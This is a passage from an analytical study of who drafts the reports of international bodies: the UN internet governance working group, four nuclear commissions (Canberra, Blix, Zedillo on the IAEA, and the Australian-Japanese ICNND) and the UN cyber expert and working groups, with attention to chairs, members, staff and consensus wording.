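Large subgroups then took the priority issues, the forum and oversight. Smaller ones worked on the roles of governments, companies and civil society, on help for developing countries, and on extra material for the background report. The staff collected text from each group and kept both drafts up to date. Desai saw it as his job to keep people moving, cajole them towards compromise, lighten the mood and "once in a while simulate anger", though he admits that some of his anger was real.

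On the last night all the members went through the short report together, making changes on a projected screen. Everyone could see each change, so it was hard to slip in wording unnoticed. They finished at about half past one on the morning of Saturday 18 June. They had not yet read the text on paper, so they allowed about another week for editorial corrections, but any change of substance needed unanimous consent. This made it hard for members to reopen the text, much as the silent procedure later did for the military AI commission. A few arguments over wording followed, and the report went to the Secretary-General on 5 July.

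### Four models of oversight

The subgroup on oversight split into four, and each part wrote its own model of who should do what.

| Model | Who would oversee ICANN's work | Link to the UN | Place of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, which would take over the US Commerce Department's functions | Anchored in the UN | Advisers |
| 2 | No new body, though governments might get a stronger advisory committee within ICANN | None for oversight | Full and equal members of a discussion forum |
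| 3 | An International Internet Council, led by governments, for policy issues involving national interests | Not specified | Advisers |
| 4 | A committee appointed by a new intergovernmental policy council | A reformed ICANN would be linked to the UN | Companies would lead the reformed ICANN; both groups would observe the policy council and join a forum as equals |

The full group took all four into the report without discussing their substance any further. Desai called them "four equally beautiful brides".

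Members could accept a list of models more easily than a single proposal. A member who wanted a UN council only had to acknowledge that other members endorsed ICANN's independence. Anyone who tried to strike out a rival model would have put their own at risk. Because nobody amended another subgroup's work, the models needed no compromise wording. The members had made this easier months earlier by describing themselves in the preliminary report as "not a negotiating body". Kummer said in Intellectual Property Watch's *Interview With Markus Kummer, Head, UN Working Group On Internet Governance* that this decision had taken some of the pressure off them. Desai adds that if the group had offered only one model, outsiders who disliked it might have rejected the rest of the report as well.

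The members did agree on some principles to precede the models. One was that no single government should have "a pre-eminent role" in international internet governance, which could only refer to the United States. Agreement was probably easier because none of the forty members was an American official.

That left open who, if anyone, should take over from the Commerce Department, which was the question behind the whole quarrel. The report does not record how many members supported each model, compare the models' costs or explain how to get from the existing arrangement to a new one. Three of the four models include a new council of governments, which could mislead a reader into thinking that three-quarters of the group wanted one. In the WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Compilation of Comments Received on the Report of the Working Group* (2005), a Japanese task force complains about the report's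 emphasis on governments and mentions the four models in particular. Deciding how many options to print and where to divide them is a form of agenda control, though here the divisions seem to have come from the members themselves.

Kummer told Intellectual Property Watch that intellectual property was so polarising that the group could only state, in very general terms, the need for a balance between owners and users. The subject has one paragraph in the report's list of issues and no recommendation of its own.

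### Who wrote it?

In his 2016 chapter, Kummer lists "writing the report and background report" among the tasks he was involved in. Desai wrote in 2005 that "practically everyone pitched in contributing some text to the final product". In a preface to Drake's collection, Desai advises chairs to involve everyone in finding solutions instead of leaving the drafting to "the formal leadership of the process".

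Kummer's claim is fair for the background report if "writing" includes compiling. Members wrote the original papers. The secretariat merged them, and Kummer credits March with forging them into a single text. March, who says he took no direct part in the members' deliberations, admits that complex arguments were condensed "sometimes brutally". A member of staff was therefore well placed to decide which of the members' arguments survived.

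Desai's description fits the short report better. According to MacLean, members wrote most of it in subgroups and staff compiled the results. Staff contributed more to the introduction and the chapter on the definition, but members also contributed a good deal to the definition itself. It describes internet governance as the development and application of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape the internet's evolution and use. The group's *Background Report* (2005) reprints earlier proposals. One, by William Drake, a member who later edited the anniversary book, refers to rules, procedures and programmes that "shape" behaviour. Another, by Ayesha Hassan of the International Chamber of Commerce, includes the words "principles, norms, rules".

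Kummer calls the process "truly member-driven" in the same chapter, so he probably did not mean that he had composed the report alone. The chair had reason to say little about the staff's share if he wanted governments to accept the report as the work of forty people. Kummer was looking back on his career and may have given less attention to other people's contributions. His description of his own job also changed. In 2005 he told Intellectual Property Watch that he had no "proactive role" in promoting the report, but by 2016 he listed promoting it among his tasks. MacLean expected the members' emails to become public. Together with the successive drafts, they would show who wrote which sentence.

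### What the short version left out

The background report has about seventy pages, and much of what was cut for the short report was detail. The section on connection costs is typical. The background report cites an ITU estimate that telephone payments from rich to developing countries came to about 40 billion dollars between 1993 and 1998, income that was disappearing as calls moved to the internet. It also gives both sides of an argument over whether competition would lower costs. The short report keeps the complaint that providers in remote countries must pay the full cost of international circuits, but drops the argument about competition.

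Shortening the text also made some claims firmer. In the background report, "some" people are concerned that a single government authorises changes to the root zone file, and others have reservations about altering a system that works. The short report lists "Unilateral control by the United States Government" as a problem, without the qualifier "some". The background report also attributes a list of possible studies to "different members", yet one of them, an analysis of how the root servers should evolve, appears in nearly identical words as a recommendation of the whole group. (The group was revising both texts at Bossey, so either could have been the source of the sentence.) Another idea on the list, a new balance between governments, companies and civil society inside ICANN, is not among the agreed recommendations.

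The most important omission from the short report is the background report's conclusion, after pages of criticism, that "in general, the existing system has functioned well for more than two decades". The short report contains nothing so favourable, and in it the members conclude that existing arrangements need "some adjustments". They may have cut the sentence deliberately, since some of them did not think a system under one government's control was working well, or they may have run out of room.

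Critics objected to what the report left out. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, told the WSIS Executive Secretariat that the report failed to document its premise that existing bodies had not met the world's needs. The US government wanted recognition that these bodies "have worked effectively". It also complained that the report ignored the need for an "enabling environment" of competition and privatisation. This was a little unfair, because the report includes the phrase in a list of things governments should do, though it doesn't discuss it. March mentions other gaps, such as access to the internet, and replies to critics that the background report covers them at length, but that report did not present the group's agreed view.

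### What governments adopted

Mansoor Khan, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, chaired the negotiations on internet governance before the Tunis summit and had to turn the report into a diplomatic text. In August 2005 he visited Kummer, the head of the group's secretariat, who took him through the report at his request. With help from the summit's secretariat, Khan then wrote a discussion paper that drew largely on the report. He had to leave out the four models because a summit needed one answer. Through Kummer's briefing, the staff's influence lasted beyond the group itself.

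According to Kummer, the summit's final document, the Tunis Agenda, broadly endorsed the group's definition, its list of issues and most of its priorities, including spam, cybercrime and the use of more languages online. He says it also endorsed the report's assessment that existing arrangements "have worked effectively", but that assessment is not in the agreed report. The closest match is the sentence in the background report, and the wording matches the American comment. Governments had restored what the group left out, probably at the request of the United States, which minded the omission most.

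The summit also adopted the group's main proposal and asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum where governments, companies and civil society could discuss the internet as equals. This became the Internet Governance Forum. Kummer's office became its secretariat, with Kummer as its head, so the staff had a personal interest in the recommendation, whether or not it influenced them. Members had favoured a forum since April, and they readily accepted the proposal at Bossey.

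Governments found it as hard to agree on oversight as the members had. They recognised a need for "enhanced cooperation", which would let all governments carry out their roles in internet policy "on an equal footing". But they set up none of the councils in the four models and left the root zone file with the Commerce Department. In 2015 the internet community was still working on a plan to replace the remaining American authority.

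## Chairs, members and staff as authors of the nuclear reports

Four nuclear commissions that reported between 1996 and 2009 left a less detailed record of their drafting than the internet working group did. The drafter is clear in only one case, the commission on the future of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

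| Commission | Members, with chairs | Staff | Who gets credit for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra Commission, 1996 | 17 | Seven people in the Australian foreign ministry | No individual, in the report's acknowledgements |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, 2006 | 14 | A Swedish ambassador as secretary-general | Its chair, Hans Blix, in a UN news story; all the members, in a UN notice from Geneva |
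| Commission on the future of the IAEA, 2008 | 18 | Two executive directors, and a coordinator whom the agency appointed | Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher |
| Australian–Japanese commission, 2009 | 15 | An office in the Australian foreign ministry | No individual, in its co-chair's account |

Gareth Evans worked on all four nuclear reports. He assembled the Canberra Commission as Australia's foreign minister and co-chaired the Australian–Japanese commission. *Weapons of Terror* (2006), from Hans Blix's Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, and the IAEA's *Reinforcing the Global Nuclear Order for Peace and Prosperity* (2008) both list him as a member. Evans leaves these two commissions out when he lists the six in which he was directly involved. This is probably an oversight, but it matters a little because he compares Blix's commission unfavourably with the one he created.

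Other people were also involved with more than one commission. Blix, as head of the IAEA, met the Canberra commissioners to discuss verification. His successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, commented on their verification annex and later set up the commission on the IAEA's future. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian parliamentarian, wrote a background paper for Canberra and then sat on Blix's commission. This overlap makes it hard to trace an idea that appears in two of the reports to one person.

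### Canberra

The chair and staff of the Canberra Commission both worked for its sponsor, the Australian government. Paul Keating, then prime minister, set up the commission in November 1995, after France had resumed nuclear testing in the South Pacific. Its chair, or convenor, was Richard Butler, Australia's ambassador to the UN. Rory Steele headed the secretariat inside the foreign ministry, and senior foreign and defence officials helped.

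The Canberra Commission thanked twenty outside specialists for background papers and five more people for comments on the verification annex, but it did not name who drafted the report or its annexes. It said the report "would not have been possible" without the secretariat and the government's other help. The members met four times, starting in late January 1996, and had to report by 31 August. The staff probably wrote most of the text, though this is only a guess from the timetable. Several members, such as the strategist Robert O'Neill and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, had written on the subject for years and could have supplied passages.

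Keating lost office while the commission was still at work, which left the secretariat in a ministry under a government that had not asked for the project. The new government was lukewarm about the report, according to Hanson (2016) in *War, Strategy and History*, a book in O'Neill's honour. The report still called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons, so the staff either faced no pressure from their new minister to change it or resisted that pressure.

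Evans writes that the commission deliberately included people who had long doubted that abolition was possible, or even desirable. General Lee Butler had commanded the American strategic nuclear forces, Field Marshal Lord Carver had been head of the British armed forces, and Robert McNamara had been US Secretary of Defense. They served with Rotblat, who had just won the Nobel Peace Prize, Ronald McCoy of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and Maj Britt Theorin, president of the International Peace Bureau. Hanson adds that Keating's government wanted the military members because defence ministries would otherwise ignore the result.

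A military career does not make someone a sceptic, though, and the two camps may have been closer than their job titles suggest. Hanson also reports that McNamara was on the steering committee of a study of nuclear elimination that began in 1994 at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. *Canberra Commission*, a notice sent to anti-nuclear groups before the first meeting, urged them to get to know the members, and one activist offered to talk to McNamara because he was on the board of her organisation.

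Accounts differ on when the members reached agreement. Hanson writes that they had no clear consensus at the outset on the problem or what to do about it, and reached a unanimous view after several meetings and many background papers. Peace Magazine reported that they all agreed on the goal of zero nuclear weapons at their first meeting. Both accounts can be true if the members accepted the goal in January and then argued about how to reach it. But one member, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, recalls in *A Call for an International Commission on WMD* that choosing total elimination was one of two crucial decisions they made during their discussions. Two American studies of the period had stopped short of total elimination. The National Academy of Sciences proposed about a thousand warheads each for the United States and Russia, and the Stimson Center proposed tens of weapons, with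 elimination as a long-term objective.

The sponsor had made that decision easier. Its terms of reference asked for a programme "to achieve a world totally free of nuclear weapons", so a member who doubted the goal was also disputing the mandate. But the sponsor had also asked the commission to consider how to maintain "a system of stable deterrence" while the weapons were being reduced, which gave the doubters something they could support. Whoever drafted the mandate in Canberra had therefore written part of the compromise before the members met.

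Dhanapala's second crucial decision was to reject the timetable for disarmament that some members had urged. This let the report keep abolition as its goal, as supporters wanted, without committing the cautious members to a date. Instead of dates, the report has "targets and guidelines" and a sequence of steps. The nuclear powers could carry out the first steps, such as taking missiles off alert and storing warheads separately, without giving up their deterrent.

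Dhanapala says the members also addressed the case for nuclear weapons before making recommendations, because its defenders deserved respect. Hanson says they conceded that the weapons might deter a nuclear attack by another nuclear state, but argued that this use would disappear along with the weapons. They also argued that modern conventional forces were enough to deter or answer other threats, a position a general could endorse without rejecting his own career.

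The report describes two possible legal forms for disarmament, additions to the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty or a new treaty to replace it, with the advantages and risks of each. The internet working group treated its four models of oversight similarly. But the Canberra members agreed on much more, since they all endorsed one goal and one order of steps.

### Blix's commission

In 2002 Dhanapala, by then the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called for a new commission covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Sweden sponsored one, Blix chaired it from the beginning of 2004, and Dhanapala became a member. Its secretary-general was Henrik Salander, a former Swedish disarmament ambassador, according to SIPRI's *Perspectives on Disarmament and International Security*.

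*Annan welcomes report urging broad steps to prevent terrorists from getting WMDs* (UN News, 2006) calls Blix the "chief author" of the 231-page report. UN Geneva (2006) attributes it to the deliberations of thirteen commissioners and their chairman. In his article *Weapons of Terror* (2007), Blix says he headed the commission and presented its report. None of these descriptions shows who wrote the first draft. Journalists often treat the chair as the author, and a UN office has good reason to stress the group. Blix may have written much of the report, or Salander's staff may have.

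Evans thinks that the commission was like-minded from the outset and that this may partly explain why its report had less impact than the Canberra Commission's. He argues that like-minded members have more pleasant meetings and agree on a text more easily, but that the text then persuades fewer people who disagreed. This is plausible, because a sceptical member forces the drafter to answer objections that a friendly group might never raise, and a sceptic who signs can later vouch for the text to other sceptics, as Lee Butler did.

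The comparison doesn't prove this, because Evans himself gives another reason for the weaker reception of Blix's report, which is that policymakers saw its sixty recommendations as an "anodyne wish-list". The Canberra report also had the advantage of novelty. Keating said that no government had previously put its name to a report backing the elimination of nuclear weapons, and *The WMD Commission One Year On* (Burroughs, 2007) places Blix's report at the end of a line of such studies. Blix's group was also not made up of campaigners, as its members included William Perry, a former US Secretary of Defense.

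The Canberra report mostly influenced other documents. Dhanapala found nearly all of the thirteen disarmament steps that governments adopted at a treaty conference in 2000 in the report, often in similar words, although he grants that the commission had not originated many of the ideas. The nuclear powers have since done little about them. Peace and Health Blog's *Thirty years on the Canberra Commission* (2026) finds opinion on the report still divided and none of its recommendations implemented. Including sceptics helped to produce a text that diplomats could reuse, but it did not persuade the governments that owned the weapons.

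### The commission on the IAEA's future

ElBaradei announced the third commission in September 2007. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, chaired it. The members first met on 25 and 26 February 2008, according to the IAEA (2008), and published a 33-page report in May.

In the report, the commission thanks Graham Allison of Harvard and Ambassador T.P. Sreenivasan as executive directors, William Martin as the project coordinator appointed by the IAEA, and Bunn, also at Harvard, who "played a key role in the research and drafting". A few weeks later, in the Belfer Center's *Reinforcing the Global Nuclear Order*, Allison and Bunn described themselves more plainly as co-executive director and "principal drafter". The entry for the report on Bunn's own publications page, *Reinforcing the Global Nuclear Order for Peace and Prosperity* (Bunn 2008), lists the commission and Bunn as joint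 authors. Bunn's role is described more strongly in his own accounts than in the commission's, but the accounts are compatible, and Bunn, a member of staff, wrote most of the report.

The commission did not publish its drafts, so readers cannot see which of Bunn's sentences the members struck out. The members' remaining objections are on the copyright page. Wolfgang Schüssel, a former chancellor of Austria, wanted a more sceptical view of nuclear energy. Three others, Rajagopala Chidambaram (scientific adviser to the Indian government), Lamberto Dini (an Italian senator) and Anne Lauvergeon (chief executive of the French reactor company Areva), felt that the text exaggerated the risks to safety and security. They also thought disarmament was outside the IAEA's remit and should not be in the report.

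Bunn and Allison were both known for their work on preventing nuclear terrorism, so the complaint about security was partly about the drafters' speciality, though that does not make the drafters wrong. In the IAEA Bulletin (2008), the commission's chair supported the chapter on disarmament too, but he credited its main point to "the large majority" of the members.

Printing the reservations gave the three objectors less power over the text. Under a strict rule of unanimity, they could have insisted on a much weaker chapter on disarmament, or none. Instead, the members endorsed the report "as a whole" without agreeing with every statement, so the chapter stayed in and the objectors kept their own position. However, a government that dislikes the chapter can quote three distinguished members against it.

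### A report on the agency's own budget

When Dhanapala called for a new commission in 2002, he suggested that it might be a UN panel, and joked that he did so "without of course any hidden agenda" of getting more money for his own department. Zedillo's commission had to deal with a real conflict of interest of this kind, because ElBaradei had asked it for advice on what his agency should do and what it should cost, and his staff supplied the background paper.

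The paper, the IAEA's *20/20 Vision for the Future* (2008), answers ElBaradei's questions to his secretariat about what kind of IAEA the world would need by 2020 and how the agency could best meet that need. It concludes that the agency would need significantly more money even if it cut less important work and became more efficient. The IAEA's *Vision for Future Gets Closer* describes the commission as reviewing the paper "as part of the IAEA Secretariat's '20/20' study", whereas the commission's report opens by declaring it "fully independent".

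The commission based one recommendation on a figure from the staff's paper. A footnote in the paper puts the shortfall for infrastructure and computer projects at €80 million. The commission recommended an immediate one-off increase of €80 million, and explained in its own footnote that it had "taken as credible" the figure in the director general's paper. But it described the money as being for, among other things, refurbishing the laboratory that analyses inspectors' samples and funding the emergency centre. According to the staff's paper, the laboratory alone needed about €50 million. The commission was open about where the number came from, but it did not say that anyone outside the agency had checked it.

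The commission went further than the paper on the regular budget. The paper's chapter on resources names no target for the budget as a whole, but the commission suggested real increases of about €50 million a year for several years, and perhaps a doubling by 2020. Allison and Bunn put the regular budget at €289 million, so the first increase would be about 17 per cent, and six such increases would double the total.

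The two documents also differ on technical cooperation, the agency's aid to developing countries in medicine, farming and other fields. The agency's staff suggested that it might do less of this work itself and concentrate on setting standards and sharing information. They listed possible cuts, including food irradiation and research in the agency's own laboratories. The commission's members, or their Harvard staff, wanted the aid programme to grow. Allison and Bunn explain that most member states have no nuclear reactor and regard this aid as the main benefit of belonging.

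There is evidence that the report was more than the agency's endorsement of itself. An outside management review in 2002 had already found signs of strain, and the amount of nuclear material that the agency had to monitor rose more than tenfold between 1984 and 2007 while its budget hardly grew in real terms. The commission also wanted the agency to reform its personnel policies and to keep its promotion of nuclear energy properly separate from its safety work, which officials might not have welcomed. It left the exact size of the annual budget increases to a later, detailed review.

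The agreement is still suspicious. Members who disagreed about nuclear energy, its risks and disarmament were unanimous that the agency needed considerably larger resources. Supporters of nuclear power could hope for more help to countries building their first reactors, and people worried about weapons could hope for more inspections. None of them had to give anything up, so no member had much reason to test the agency's case. ElBaradei said the report "did not disappoint", according to World Nuclear News' *'Bold agenda' for future of the IAEA*, and sent it to member states with the IAEA staff's paper as an annex.

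The staff's paper supplied the €80 million figure and probably much of the argument for more funding. It did not determine the larger sums, and an independent body with other sources might well have recommended an increase too. To separate these influences, the commission could have asked someone with no stake in the answer for a second budget estimate.

### The Australian–Japanese commission

Evans and Yoriko Kawaguchi, a former foreign minister of Japan, co-chaired the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament (ICNND), which Australia and Japan sponsored. Its secretariat, like the Canberra Commission's, was in the Australian foreign ministry. The ICNND gave that address in a paper for the 2010 review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (ICNND 2010).

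A confidential cable from the US embassy in Canberra, in the WikiLeaks (2008) collection, describes the first meeting, held in Sydney in October 2008. The members planned seven meetings over eighteen months and twenty papers on particular issues. The head of the secretariat reported that they discussed the subject broadly without seeking consensus on specific positions. As the cable shows, staff may speak to governments during a commission's work as well as draft for its members. By Evans's count, the commission eventually held four full meetings and four large regional ones, and finished a 300-page report in not much more than a year.

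Evans does not say in his survey who drafted the report, though he does explain one choice about its form. Many of the recommendations were identical to those of Blix's commission, but this time the authors sorted them into agendas for the short term (to 2012), the medium term (to 2025) and the period after that. Evans had sat on both commissions and thought the earlier list had drawn little response, so the new arrangement was quite possibly his idea. He believes it won the report a better reception, though he concedes that it had only a limited direct effect on the language of the 2010 conference.

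The commission also gave people with hawkish reputations a different role, as advisers. According to Hanson, its advisory board included Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and George Robertson, a former British defence secretary and head of NATO. Advisers lend a commission credibility and can raise objections, but they do not have to sign the report, so the drafter has fewer people to satisfy but loses the benefit of a sceptic's signature. An Australian Parliament committee warned at the time that the commission must not suffer the same fate as the Canberra Commission.

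### Chair, members or staff

A chair who writes the report can give it a consistent voice and defend every line in public. The chair has also heard the private objections, which seldom reach the minutes. But the chair also rules on disputes about the text, and is then defending their own sentences. In the setter model, such a chair has both the right to propose and a large say over amendments. Blix would have had both powers if he was the "chief author".

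Members who write the report themselves bring their own knowledge to it and find it harder to disown. Members of the internet working group wrote their own report, and so, to some extent, did members of the commission on military AI. But this takes time, and eighteen people as senior as the members of Zedillo's commission could hardly have written a report together in three months.

Staff are faster and more consistent than the members, and can be better informed. Bunn's work illustrates these advantages. But when staff draft the report, members may sign a document whose emphasis they dislike, as the reservations on the copyright page show.

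Evans wants a chair to ensure that the consultation is credible, the analysis sharp, the prose readable and the report well publicised. He says capable staff can do much of this, as can two or three energetic members when there is "a certain elegant lassitude at the top". But he thinks nobody else can readily settle the members' disagreements, and that chairs give up on this too early and accept vague wording. He argues that if a small group of experienced people who want a solution cannot agree on anything meaningful, governments never will.

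Evans does not explain why staff cannot do it, but the reason is probably rank. An official can tell a former prime minister that he has lost the argument, but has no authority to make him accept it. Desai's paper for the Brundtland Commission is an obvious objection to Evans's view. Staff can devise a settlement, sometimes better than the members can, but they still need the members to accept it and a chair to end the discussion.

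Evans adds that experienced commissioners learn to tell which objections a colleague will dissent over and which are only for the record. A drafter needs to know this to decide which passages have to change. Staff who attend every meeting can pick up some of it, but a consultant who works from the minutes would find it much harder.

### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

A newer UN body will face the same choice under stricter limits. In December 2024 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, over the opposition of Britain, France and Russia. The Secretary-General appointed its 21 members in July 2025. They are due to report in 2027 on the physical and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to the following decades. Because the assessment is scientific, they do not have to agree on a path to disarmament as the Canberra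 members did.

The UN's disarmament office supports the panel, and the Assembly invited other UN agencies to contribute studies and data. The mandate makes the panel responsible for the report but does not name a drafter. The panel's members are specialists and could write the chapters themselves. The summary is harder to divide among them, because whoever writes it has to choose which war scenarios to put first and how to express uncertainties, such as how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere.

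## Reaching consensus in the UN cyber groups

Diplomats negotiating a UN report answer to their governments, whereas the nuclear commissioners had to satisfy only themselves and one another. An expert who likes a sentence may have instructions to reject it. Eight UN bodies have negotiated over cyber security in this way since 2004: six groups of governmental experts and two open-ended working groups, which any member state could join. All worked by consensus, which diplomats at the UN almost always take to mean unanimity, according to the Stimson Center's *Discord and Diplomacy*. A drafter therefore has to satisfy the most reluctant government, as in the unanimous version of the setter model.

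| Body | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2004–2005 | 15 states | No report |
| Experts, 2009–2010 | 15 states | Report |
| Experts, 2012–2013 | 15 states | Report, with the first agreement that international law applies |
| Experts, 2014–2015 | 20 states | Report, with eleven voluntary norms |
| Experts, 2016–2017 | 25 states | No report |
| Experts, 2019–2021 | 25 states | Report in May 2021 |
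| First working group, 2019–2021 | All member states | Report in March 2021, plus a chair's summary |
| Second working group, 2021–2025 | All member states | Three annual reports and a final report in July 2025 |

Accounts of the first failure differ. According to the *Information Security Fact Sheet* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the experts debated whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. In *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, James Lewis, an American researcher who served several later groups, blames US opposition. Both explanations may be right, since Lewis also thinks that Russia, which had brought the subject to the UN in 1998, wanted an agreement that would constrain speech. UNODA serves every member state, so it has good reason not to blame any one of them.

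### Who did what

UNODA's influence begins before a group meets. It suggests which states should supply experts, and the Secretary-General decides, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). It also provides the group's secretary. In their opening letters to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) and its 2015 report of the same name, the chairs thank Ewen Buchanan of UNODA for serving as secretary. They also thank UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which served as "consultant" and sent Lewis and Kerstin Vignard to represent it.

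Lewis worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and sources describe his role in the groups differently. *James Andrew Lewis*, a biography from the French university Cnam, calls him "rapporteur" of the 2010, 2013 and 2015 groups, while the World Economic Forum's *James Lewis* calls him their "advisor". The difference matters because an adviser might not write any of the text.

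Lewis's own recollections are the best evidence of his role, and he claims little credit in them. He writes that the drafters of the early reports used two Cold War agreements, the Helsinki Final Act and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, as models for confidence-building measures, the steps that rivals take to reassure each other. The agreements appealed to the Russian chair of the 2010 group, who had long experience of arms control. Lewis does not say who suggested them or who wrote the text. He probably drafted a good deal of it, since consultants like him are usually hired to do that, but his title of rapporteur is weak evidence that he decided what the reports included.

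At least one important subject came from a member. Lewis recalls that the South African expert insisted on including capacity-building, meaning help for countries with weaker cyber defences, in the 2010 report. That report's recommendations contain eleven words on the subject, according to a chapter on UN negotiations in *A Handbook for the Practice of Cyber Diplomacy* (Salvi, Tiirmaa-Klaar and Lewis 2026). Capacity-building has since become one of the main subjects of the talks.

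Later groups had different help. Kavanagh (2023) writes in *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* that she was a consultant to the 2016–2017 group. By 2021, UNODA and UNIDIR had a joint support team. The chair thanked its members, without naming them, in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021).

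UNIDIR appears in the reports it helped with. In 2015 the experts wrote that states could ask it for further studies, and in 2021 they recommended its online Cyber Policy Portal as a place to share information. Both sentences advertised the services of the institute that was helping to prepare the text, although the experts may have wanted them and they are unlikely to have annoyed any government.

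### From the first draft to the package

A working group of 193 states cannot write a report together, so the chair provides a draft for them to negotiate. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired the second working group and issued its drafts. For the final report, he issued a "zero draft" and then a revision as the basis for negotiations at the last session, according to CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*. Readers cannot tell from a chair's text what, if anything, the chair's own diplomats and UNODA contributed to it.

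In the smaller expert groups, members helped broker agreement. The 2015 chair thanked five of the twenty experts, from France, Kenya, Pakistan, Spain and Britain, for facilitating discussions on the draft. None came from the United States, Russia or China, whose experts would have found it harder to appear neutral.

Private consultations let an expert find out what another government could accept without either side having to say so in the full meeting. The experts valued this privacy. Lewis recalls that when an American technology company invited them to speak at a dinner in 2013, none of them did. Jürg Lauber, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the first working group, writes in a foreword to the handbook that online meetings leave little room for "informal exchange, where the real diplomacy happens". The 2019–2021 experts managed without much of this exchange. They consulted informally between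 meetings when the pandemic postponed their third session, and they held their last two sessions online, but they had already spent two weeks together in New York and Geneva.

Successive drafts usually lose substance, because under consensus the easiest way to meet an objection is to delete the disputed sentence. In 2022 Gafoor wanted concrete steps in the second working group's first annual report. Global Partners Digital (2022), a campaign group, reported that the draft went through two major revisions in July and that states cut it further during the week of the meeting. Few of the steps in the original draft remained.

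A small addition to the text sometimes preserves consensus better than a cut. On the last day of the 2023 talks, most states were ready to accept Gafoor's final draft, but Russia wanted it to give more attention to a binding treaty. A Greek delegate quoted by Global Partners Digital (2023) called what followed "footnote diplomacy". The resulting report put slightly more emphasis on the possibility of new legal obligations, and the group kept its consensus.

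Drafters also reuse sentences that governments have already accepted. In 2013 the experts agreed that state sovereignty, and the principles that flow from it, apply to what states do with information technology. The sentence reappears almost unchanged in the 2015 and 2021 reports. The 2021 experts also reprinted all eleven norms from 2015 and added guidance underneath, which they called an "additional layer of understanding". The General Assembly had by consensus called on all states to be guided by the 2015 report, so a government that objected to a reused sentence in 2021 had to explain why it had accepted it before.

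Old language also blocks new ideas. Lewis notes that the eleven norms do not address cloud computing or artificial intelligence. He considers later proposals for additions "marginal or redundant", including those from a Dutch-funded commission, evidently the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. Its first chair, Marina Kaljurand, had been Estonia's expert in the 2015 group, but this did not make the commission's norms easier to add.

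The verb determines how strongly a sentence commits anyone. In 2015 the experts wrote that "States must observe" sovereignty, but they only "noted" a code of conduct that China, Russia and four Central Asian countries had proposed. This put the proposal in the report without anyone else endorsing it. The 2021 experts noted it again in nearly the same words.

Lauber dealt with unagreed proposals differently from the internet governance group, which had put four rival models into its agreed report. In Digital Watch's *Where do negotiations take place* (2024), he recalls that he wanted the first working group's report to include the members' many ideas even where they disagreed, but some states would not agree even to a list. He therefore split the document into a part that everyone accepted and a chair's summary for which he alone was responsible, so that any government could say "it's nice,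 but I didn't agree with that". The 2021 experts moved some of their differences into a separate compendium of national views on international law, which UNODA published in the original languages.

The last step is to present everything that remains as a package. On 10 July 2025 Gafoor (2025) wrote to all delegations to ask for "utmost flexibility" and adoption the next morning. Digital Watch reported that he had promised them the final version by nine that evening, which left them one night to read it and consult their capitals. It also reported that in the meeting he called the text a "finely balanced package" and warned that reopening it could upset the balance. Delegations could in effect only accept or reject it, and rejecting it would have put the planned successor body at risk.

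### How international law applies

The most disputed passage in these reports is about the law that governs cyber operations. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, "is applicable". They did not specify in that sentence what it applied to or which parts of it they meant. They wrote elsewhere that how it applied needed "further study".

The 2015 group gave international law its own section and made two additions. One noted "the inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law". A lawyer would recognise this as a reference to self-defence, which the Charter calls an inherent right, but the section does not use the word.

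The other addition was a list of "established international legal principles", namely "humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction". They come from international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from military targets, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. According to Hebrew University's *The UN Cyber Groups, GGE and OEWG*, the group left out the term "humanitarian law" to reach consensus.

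According to Lewis, Russia and China argued that direct references to the law of war would legitimise conflict in cyberspace, which they said should be a "zone of peace". They refused to have the four principles named among the norms, but accepted them in the section on law as long as the text there did not identify their source. (Lewis cites the paragraph as 29(d), but it is 28(d).) Without a stated source, the list is vaguer than it looks, because necessity and proportionality also limit self-defence. The experts weakened it further by adding "where applicable" and by noting the principles rather than affirming them.

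The next group ended in 2017 without producing a report. Its members disagreed about humanitarian law, self-defence and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's wrongful act), according to ASIL's *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* names Russia, China and Cuba among those who objected to the term "international humanitarian law".

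Politics seems a likelier cause of the failure than drafting. The group had a specialist consultant, Kavanagh, and an agreed text to build on. The handbook's editors write that leading countries had by then learned to send experts with negotiating skills, whereas the first two groups had often included technical specialists or academics. But relations between the governments were bad, partly because of Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. Governments that were content with the 2015 report also lost little by refusing more, because that report would still stand if the talks failed.

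In May 2021 the sixth group agreed on wording. It noted that "international humanitarian law applies only in situations of armed conflict", repeated the four principles, and added that recalling them "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". Supporters of the law had succeeded in getting it named in a consensus report for the first time. The word "only" was a concession to Russia and China, and the statement about legitimizing conflict explicitly answered their objection.

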